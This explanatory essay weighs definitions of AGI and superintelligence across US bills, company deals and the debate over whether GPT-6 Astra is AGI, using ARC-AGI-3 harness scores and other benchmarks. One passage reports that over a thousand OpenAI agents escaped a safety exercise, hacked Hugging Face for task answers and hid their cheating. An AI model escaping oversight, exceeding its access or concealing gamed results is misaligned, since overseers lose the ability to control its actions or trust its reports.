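The companies dropped the clause in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* explains that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to an overall cap. These terms depend on dates and sums of money, which anyone can check.

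The immediate cause of the new deal was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, so the removal doesn't prove that the companies had given up on defining AGI. But it eliminated a likely source of conflict. Five months later, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived with Astra.

Fixed dates suited Microsoft and OpenAI because the two companies were mainly dividing up money. Fixed dates would not work for a hospital that wants to pay a bonus once a system can read scans without supervision. The hospital's contract should name the type of scan, the acceptable error rate, the harness, and an independent tester with private test cases, but it need not mention AGI.

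### What the proposed US ban would cover

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, used a narrower definition, covering AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both documents also cover AI that could disempower humanity, whatever its range of abilities.

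To see how much the change matters, suppose a regulator divides thinking into 20 domains and compares each system with a typical adult. The table leaves out the test for disempowerment.

| System | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceeds" across "most domains" |
|---|---|---|
| Better in 1 domain, worse in 19 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Better in 8, worse in 12 | Probably covered | Not covered |
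| Equal in all 20 | Covered | Not covered |
| Better in 11, worse in 9 | Covered | Covered |
| Far better in all 20 | Covered | Covered |

Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceeds" would probably do little to exempt human-level AGI, because a system that exactly equals people in every domain is unlikely ever to exist. The change matters more for easy tasks on which both people and machines get full marks, since no machine can exceed a perfect score. Replacing "a broad range" with "most" probably makes a bigger difference, because eight domains out of 20 could easily count as a broad range.

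Even the narrower wording covers much more than researchers usually mean by superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that the word generally refers to AI beyond AGI. Bostrom's definition requires that a machine greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains, whereas the ban would cover a machine slightly better than people in 11 domains out of 20. It would probably also outlaw the goal in OpenAI's charter, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

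Neither wording specifies which humans the machine has to beat. The best models of late 2026 can write programs and prove theorems that a typical adult can't read, so a prosecutor who used typical adults for comparison could argue that the ban already applies to these models. The case is much weaker if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field. The list of domains matters too. The fourth system in the table is better in 11 of 20 domains, but if the regulator split two of the other nine into three each, the system would be better in 11 of 24, no longer a majority.

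Researchers can publish a result under several definitions and let readers choose, but defendants can't choose which definition applies to them. Some people who recklessly break the bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. A workable law would settle this in advance, by naming the comparison group and the tests or by requiring an agency to publish them before anyone can be prosecuted.

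The September summary also covers AI that developers "can easily" modify to reach the threshold. Without that phrase, a company could switch off a system's long-term memory, sell the memory as a separate product and claim that neither part was a superintelligence. The phrase also accounts for harnesses, since a model that falls short of the threshold in one may reach it in another. But developers often don't know what an easy modification will achieve until someone tries it, so a company could break the law without knowing.

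### Defining superintelligence by danger

The separate test for disempowerment covers systems that are dangerous without being broad. A machine that could seize control of power grids and weapons might be worse than people in 15 of 20 domains, so the test on range would miss it. The disempowerment test also fits the sponsors' purpose better, because Sanders's main worry is that people will lose control of AI, and a machine that writes better novels than anyone else doesn't threaten that control.

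The wording of this test also changed. The first summary covered AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", but the later release mentions only overthrowing it. The word "undermining" might have covered some fairly ordinary software, since a system that spreads false rumours about an election could arguably undermine a government.

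Testing for this ability is harder than testing for range. Nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government, and whether it would succeed depends partly on its targets. A model might be able to disable a country's power grid one year but not the next, because engineers had repaired the weaknesses it relied on. It would then no longer count as a superintelligence, even though the model itself had not changed. A law can reasonably use such a definition because it is meant to prevent harm, but the definition would be useless for measuring progress in AI.

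Regulators would have to look for abilities that a takeover would require. The bill does something like this by also banning AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These characteristics are much easier to test for than superintelligence, but they also cover many more systems.

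Some existing systems may already fall under the bill's list of precursors to superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their task, and tried to hide their cheating. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the list could stop companies from building systems like these long before anyone had to decide what superintelligence is. Most of the bill's practical effect might come from this list.

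An earlier Senate bill combines its conditions differently. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, counts AI as superintelligence only if it has, or could easily be given, three characteristics:

- It can work effectively on its own for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
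- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

A system that answered every question better than any person but never acted on its own would meet only the second condition. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence would exclude it, though Sanders and Casar's would include it. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would also exclude a narrow system that could take over a country, because it fails the condition on range.

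Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and have it assess whether superintelligence seems likely. The bill's definition of superintelligence can include loose words such as "potentially" and "plausibly" because officials would use it to decide what to watch for, and building a system that meets it would not be a crime. A criminal ban that used the same words would leave developers unsure what was illegal.

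### Rules that apply before training

A ban on development also has to apply before a system exists, when nobody can test what it can do. Both bills therefore base some of their rules on the computing power used in training, which developers can estimate beforehand and count as they go. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25, a tenth as much, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

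Computing power is easy to measure, but its connection with ability keeps changing. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a result that once took 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, far below the limit. The secretary in charge of the new department would adjust the limit every year, which allows for these improvements but gives one official a great deal of power. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose changes that take effect only if Congress approves them, which is safer against abuse but probably too slow.

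A limit on computation would be a poor goal for researchers because reaching it would teach them nothing useful. It suits the pause because a developer can tell in advance whether a project will exceed it. The permanent ban on superintelligence still depends on abilities that may only become apparent after training.

### The October 2025 statement, the British bill and Trump's new name

Public appeals can use broader language than statutes. In October 2025, a statement signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. That threshold is far higher than either of Sanders and Casar's wordings, so someone could sign the statement and consistently oppose their bill. The statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition, quoted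 in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), are broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Sanders and Casar's prohibition, by contrast, is permanent unless Congress changes the law.

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the United Kingdom also have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Once more than one country has a ban, the definitions have to be compatible. If one country banned AI that exceeds humans in most domains and another banned only AI that exceeds them in all domains, a company could move its project to the second. An international agreement, which Sanders and Casar want, would need one threshold and a way for each side to check that the other is keeping to it.

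President Trump made the vocabulary more confusing on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams reports that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, which would extend the term to ordinary AI systems such as spam filters.

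The new name would not alter a law that contains its own definition, but it could change what people think the law does. Voters who have learned the name might take a ban on superintelligence for a ban on all AI. The confusion affected the debate immediately. When Trump said "We will only encourage superintelligence", Casar replied that experts warn superintelligence could kill countless people. Under his own new terminology, Trump may only have been promising to encourage AI in general.

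Neither version of the Sanders and Casar bill has become law. The Senate version, S. 5493, is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda. Landes treats these as three separate demands in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They match the main parts of the existing bill, which Ansari helped introduce.

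Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so both versions will expire in early January 2027. Sanders intends to reintroduce his in the new Congress, according to TechRadar. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Reintroducing the bill would at least let its sponsors specify which humans a machine has to exceed, and in which domains.

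## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

Anyone judging a claim that AGI has arrived has to settle what the words mean, work out which system they refer to, and compare the evidence with each criterion. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, left most of this work to others when they linked the arrival of AGI to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

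When reporters asked Brockman whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Huang was more direct, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that trained Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* quotes his post in full.

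Brockman reshared Huang's claim, adding that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". No test of Astra could refute that. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and that Astra still fell short of AGI by conventional definitions, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). He did, since Nvidia sells the chips, and that is a good reason to check the claim but not evidence that it is false.

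### Finding a definition

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published a comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) confirms that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

Brockman and Huang had both described AGI earlier in the year, though, as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports. Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to have uneven abilities but do almost any intellectual task that people use a computer for. Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, but he meant only an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

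Huang's two statements are hard to reconcile. If he still meant the same thing by AGI in September, then by his account it had arrived months before Astra, and if he meant something stricter, he didn't say what. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*, he had also recently suggested the term was effectively meaningless. Brockman's description is more useful because it can be checked against tests of computer use.

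### Fixing the system

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for moving fluids always have smooth solutions. As the AGI Society points out, a stronger internal model found the proof. Astra only turned it into a form that a computer could verify, which is impressive in itself. Some readers will have taken the proof as support for the claim about Astra, but a judge who credits Astra with the discovery is assessing a nonexistent system that combines the best results of two models.

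If a high average on benchmarks makes Astra an AGI, it also makes Anthropic's Fable 5.1 one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that Fable 5.1 was still ahead of Astra on the Artificial Analysis index when Astra came out, so by that standard Huang should have congratulated Anthropic instead.

The harness also has to be fixed, and for Astra the choice made an enormous difference.

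### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded that score with a "provider adapter" and 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

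| Model | Standard harness | Harness using the provider's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own run, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November figures for the standard harness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher November scores.

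Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two columns. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage made this mistake. Within each column, the improvement is still large, from 7.8% to 62.7% or from 38.3% to 99.9%. But the choice of harness can change which model ranks first. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 when each used its provider's features, but lost to it in the standard harness.

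The Next Web also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. Keeping track of earlier moves evidently mattered more to the score than reasoning did.

Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. High scores from the first kind may not carry over to unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game in a hand-written harness, and zero on an unfamiliar one. Astra's adapter contains no strategies for the games, and a person playing them also remembers earlier moves without having to choose what to write down. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what a customer can get from Astra, though the 62.7% is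 better for comparing companies.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs as well as on whether it finishes. At launch, the score for a level was

(actions by the human baseline / actions by the AI)²

up to a maximum of 1. An AI that took twice as many actions as the baseline earned 25%, and one that took ten times as many earned 1%. The baseline was then the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median of the players who completed the level, which is easier to match. If the median player needs one and a half times as many actions as the second-best, the change could multiply a score by 2.25 at most. That can't explain a rise from below 1% in March to 62.7%.

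In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so Astra met the efficiency requirement for learning one kind of game.

ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned when it launched the test that a full score would not be proof of AGI, for the good reason that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also says that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, which Astra did not fully do. A high score is also possible without anything like a frontier model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team in the year's open contest scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an offline program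 that nobody has called an AGI.

### Computer use and professional work

The AGI Society lists several of OpenAI's own results for Astra on practical work:

| Benchmark | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line jobs) | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is far above any of these. The gap fits a warning that Marcus gave before the release. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. He added that mathematics is a special case, because software can check the answers and generate endless practice problems. Models that do well on one popular benchmark usually do well on the rest, so success in mathematics is still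 some evidence of other abilities, but it can't replace testing them.

Information Age quotes Brockman saying at the launch that Astra "can zip through spreadsheets" and often navigates web pages at superhuman speed. His earlier description of AGI requires it to complete almost any such task, but Astra failed more than one in four on OSWorld 2.0. If a job consisted of five tasks like these, and failures were independent and uncorrected, Astra would finish the whole job only 20% of the time (0.726⁵).

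These percentages don't show that Astra is worse than people, because the results didn't include people's scores on the same tasks. They also don't show whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. GDPval, which uses professional assignments, is the obvious benchmark for that, but OpenAI published no GDPval score for the model, according to EconoTimes (2026). Even a high score wouldn't show whether the model could hold a job for a year.

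For some older tests on the AGI Society's list, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the only evidence comes from Astra's predecessors. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something its designers can't explain. It is a poor guide because developers can't fully explain how today's models produce even ordinary answers. The list also includes the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Astra has no body, and whether that counts against it depends on whether AGI includes physical work.

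### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus supported his reply to Huang with ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

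Marcus and Brundage write that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four would test the most proficient people alive.

| Task | Who can do it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Ordinary adults | Nothing conclusive |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults | Nothing conclusive |
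| Write obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adults | Nothing conclusive |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adults | Strong: Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | Weak: Astra formatted a contract in a demonstration |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Experts | Mixed: 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
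| Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize | The very best | Nothing conclusive |
| Write screenplays that could win an Oscar | The very best | Nothing conclusive |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries almost unaided | The very best | Disputed: other models have solved famous problems in mathematics |
| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | The very best | Strong: Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

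In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem and other users discuss Marcus's first reaction to Astra, in which he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. After Huang's post, he credited Astra with one or two. Neither count is official, because a panel of judges that both men accept will decide. The panel may also credit a task that nobody has bothered to attempt, if it would be feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

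Progress has been fastest on the proof task. In August, Marcus quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who said that turning human-written proofs into strict logic did not seem close to being solved. The next month, Astra did this with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, though an AI had written that proof. The bet requires success on every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and someone still has to run that test.

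The research firm Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that he helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which describes a well-educated adult, but answered Huang with tasks that look more like superintelligence. The tasks are older than both Astra and that definition, so Marcus did not invent them to deny Astra credit, but they can't support his answer to Huang. He and Brundage agreed that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence for generality, and it doesn't follow that doing fewer is evidence against it. Ordinary adults or experts can do only six of the tasks, so Brundage would lose the bet if a machine had all their abilities and no more.

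Forrester bases its own verdict on criteria it published in August 2025, which include learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra wrote its own software libraries during games, so Forrester gives it full credit for building tools. It barely passes the learning criterion, because what it learns disappears at the end of the run. Forrester concludes that Astra has reached "competent AGI", the lowest of four stages. Writing the criteria down beforehand was good practice, but a system at the lowest stage only has to work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision, which requires very little generality.

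### Earlier claims that AGI was already here

Before Huang, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas now calls language an "AGI-complete" task, because mastering it leads to much broader abilities. Musser objects that this isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly separated in language models. His argument explains well why these models have such broad abilities, but it sets no minimum level of performance, so anyone who accepts it has to regard Astra as merely a better AGI than the ones before it.

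In February 2026, Chen and colleagues also claimed in a *Nature* comment that AI had reached human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse success on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that language models produce increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations of intelligence, and that people who see AGI in them have weakened the term's original meaning.

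Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about benchmarks, but their history is selective. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, already referred to replacing people in industrial and military operations, so defining AGI by useful work is not a recent corruption. They also cite Legg and Hutter, whose score depends only on how well an agent does across environments, so an agent that did well everywhere by statistical approximation would score high. The strongest demand Quattrociocchi and colleagues made was for evidence of competence in new situations, and Astra's results on games it had never seen now provide some.

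According to Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, the philosopher Edward Feser argued that the *Nature* comment's definition of intelligence was inadequate. More test results can't settle an objection to the definition.

### Creativity, learning and efficiency

Ben Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. He also said that it still lacked a creative spark and that current models can't keep learning as they work. The first remark doesn't count against Astra, because a machine can match people without doing anything that an AI pioneer can't. Things that Goertzel can do and Astra can't would count against it, and continual learning is the clearest example. It matters a great deal under definitions of AGI that include long-term memory or the ability to grow into a job.

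Joscha Bach's complaint about efficiency covers computing power as well as data, since he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need so much computing power for simple queries. According to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer actions than people to master the ARC-AGI-3 games, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817. That is $139 per game even if the run covered all 135 games the benchmark had at launch. ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 per game, including a bonus for finishing, and estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra is therefore more efficient than people in its use of experience within a game but far less efficient in its use of energy, so a definition that includes the phrase "as efficiently as a human" has to specify which kind of efficiency it means.

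### Verdicts by definition

Early in 2026, Todd considered four leading definitions of AGI and concluded that AI did not yet meet any of them. Some of his reasons have since weakened. He wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation and could not beat children at Pokémon, but Astra completes most of its computer tasks and reportedly finished the puzzle game Portal in a few hours. His point about learning over long periods still stands.

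The table applies the main definitions of AGI to GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI released it. A test could settle a dispute about facts, but people who agree on every result could still disagree about whether the model is AGI because they define the term differently.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict on Astra | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| Can do an open-ended range of tasks without specific training (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met, as it was by 2023 | Words: whether breadth is enough at any level |
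| Passes for a person in conversation (Turing) | Probably met, judging by earlier models | Words: whether passing matters |
| "Competent" stage (Forrester) | Barely met | Words: whether supervised work in one domain is general |
| Creates a short-lived billion-dollar app (Huang, earlier in 2026) | Not shown | Facts, though few others would accept the definition |
| Does almost any intellectual task on a computer (Brockman, earlier in 2026) | Not met | Mostly facts; "almost any" needs a number |
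| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Shown only for one kind of game | Both: other skills are untested, and "efficiently" has several meanings |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Facts, once someone lists the jobs |
| Matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind) | Not shown | Facts, once someone lists the tasks |
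| Matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly not met, because of long-term memory | Facts: nobody has published Astra's ten scores |
| Does eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not met by Marcus's count; the judges have not ruled | Facts, but whether AGI requires this is about words |
| Needs far less data and computing than today's models (Bach) | Not met | Words: whether efficiency is part of intelligence |
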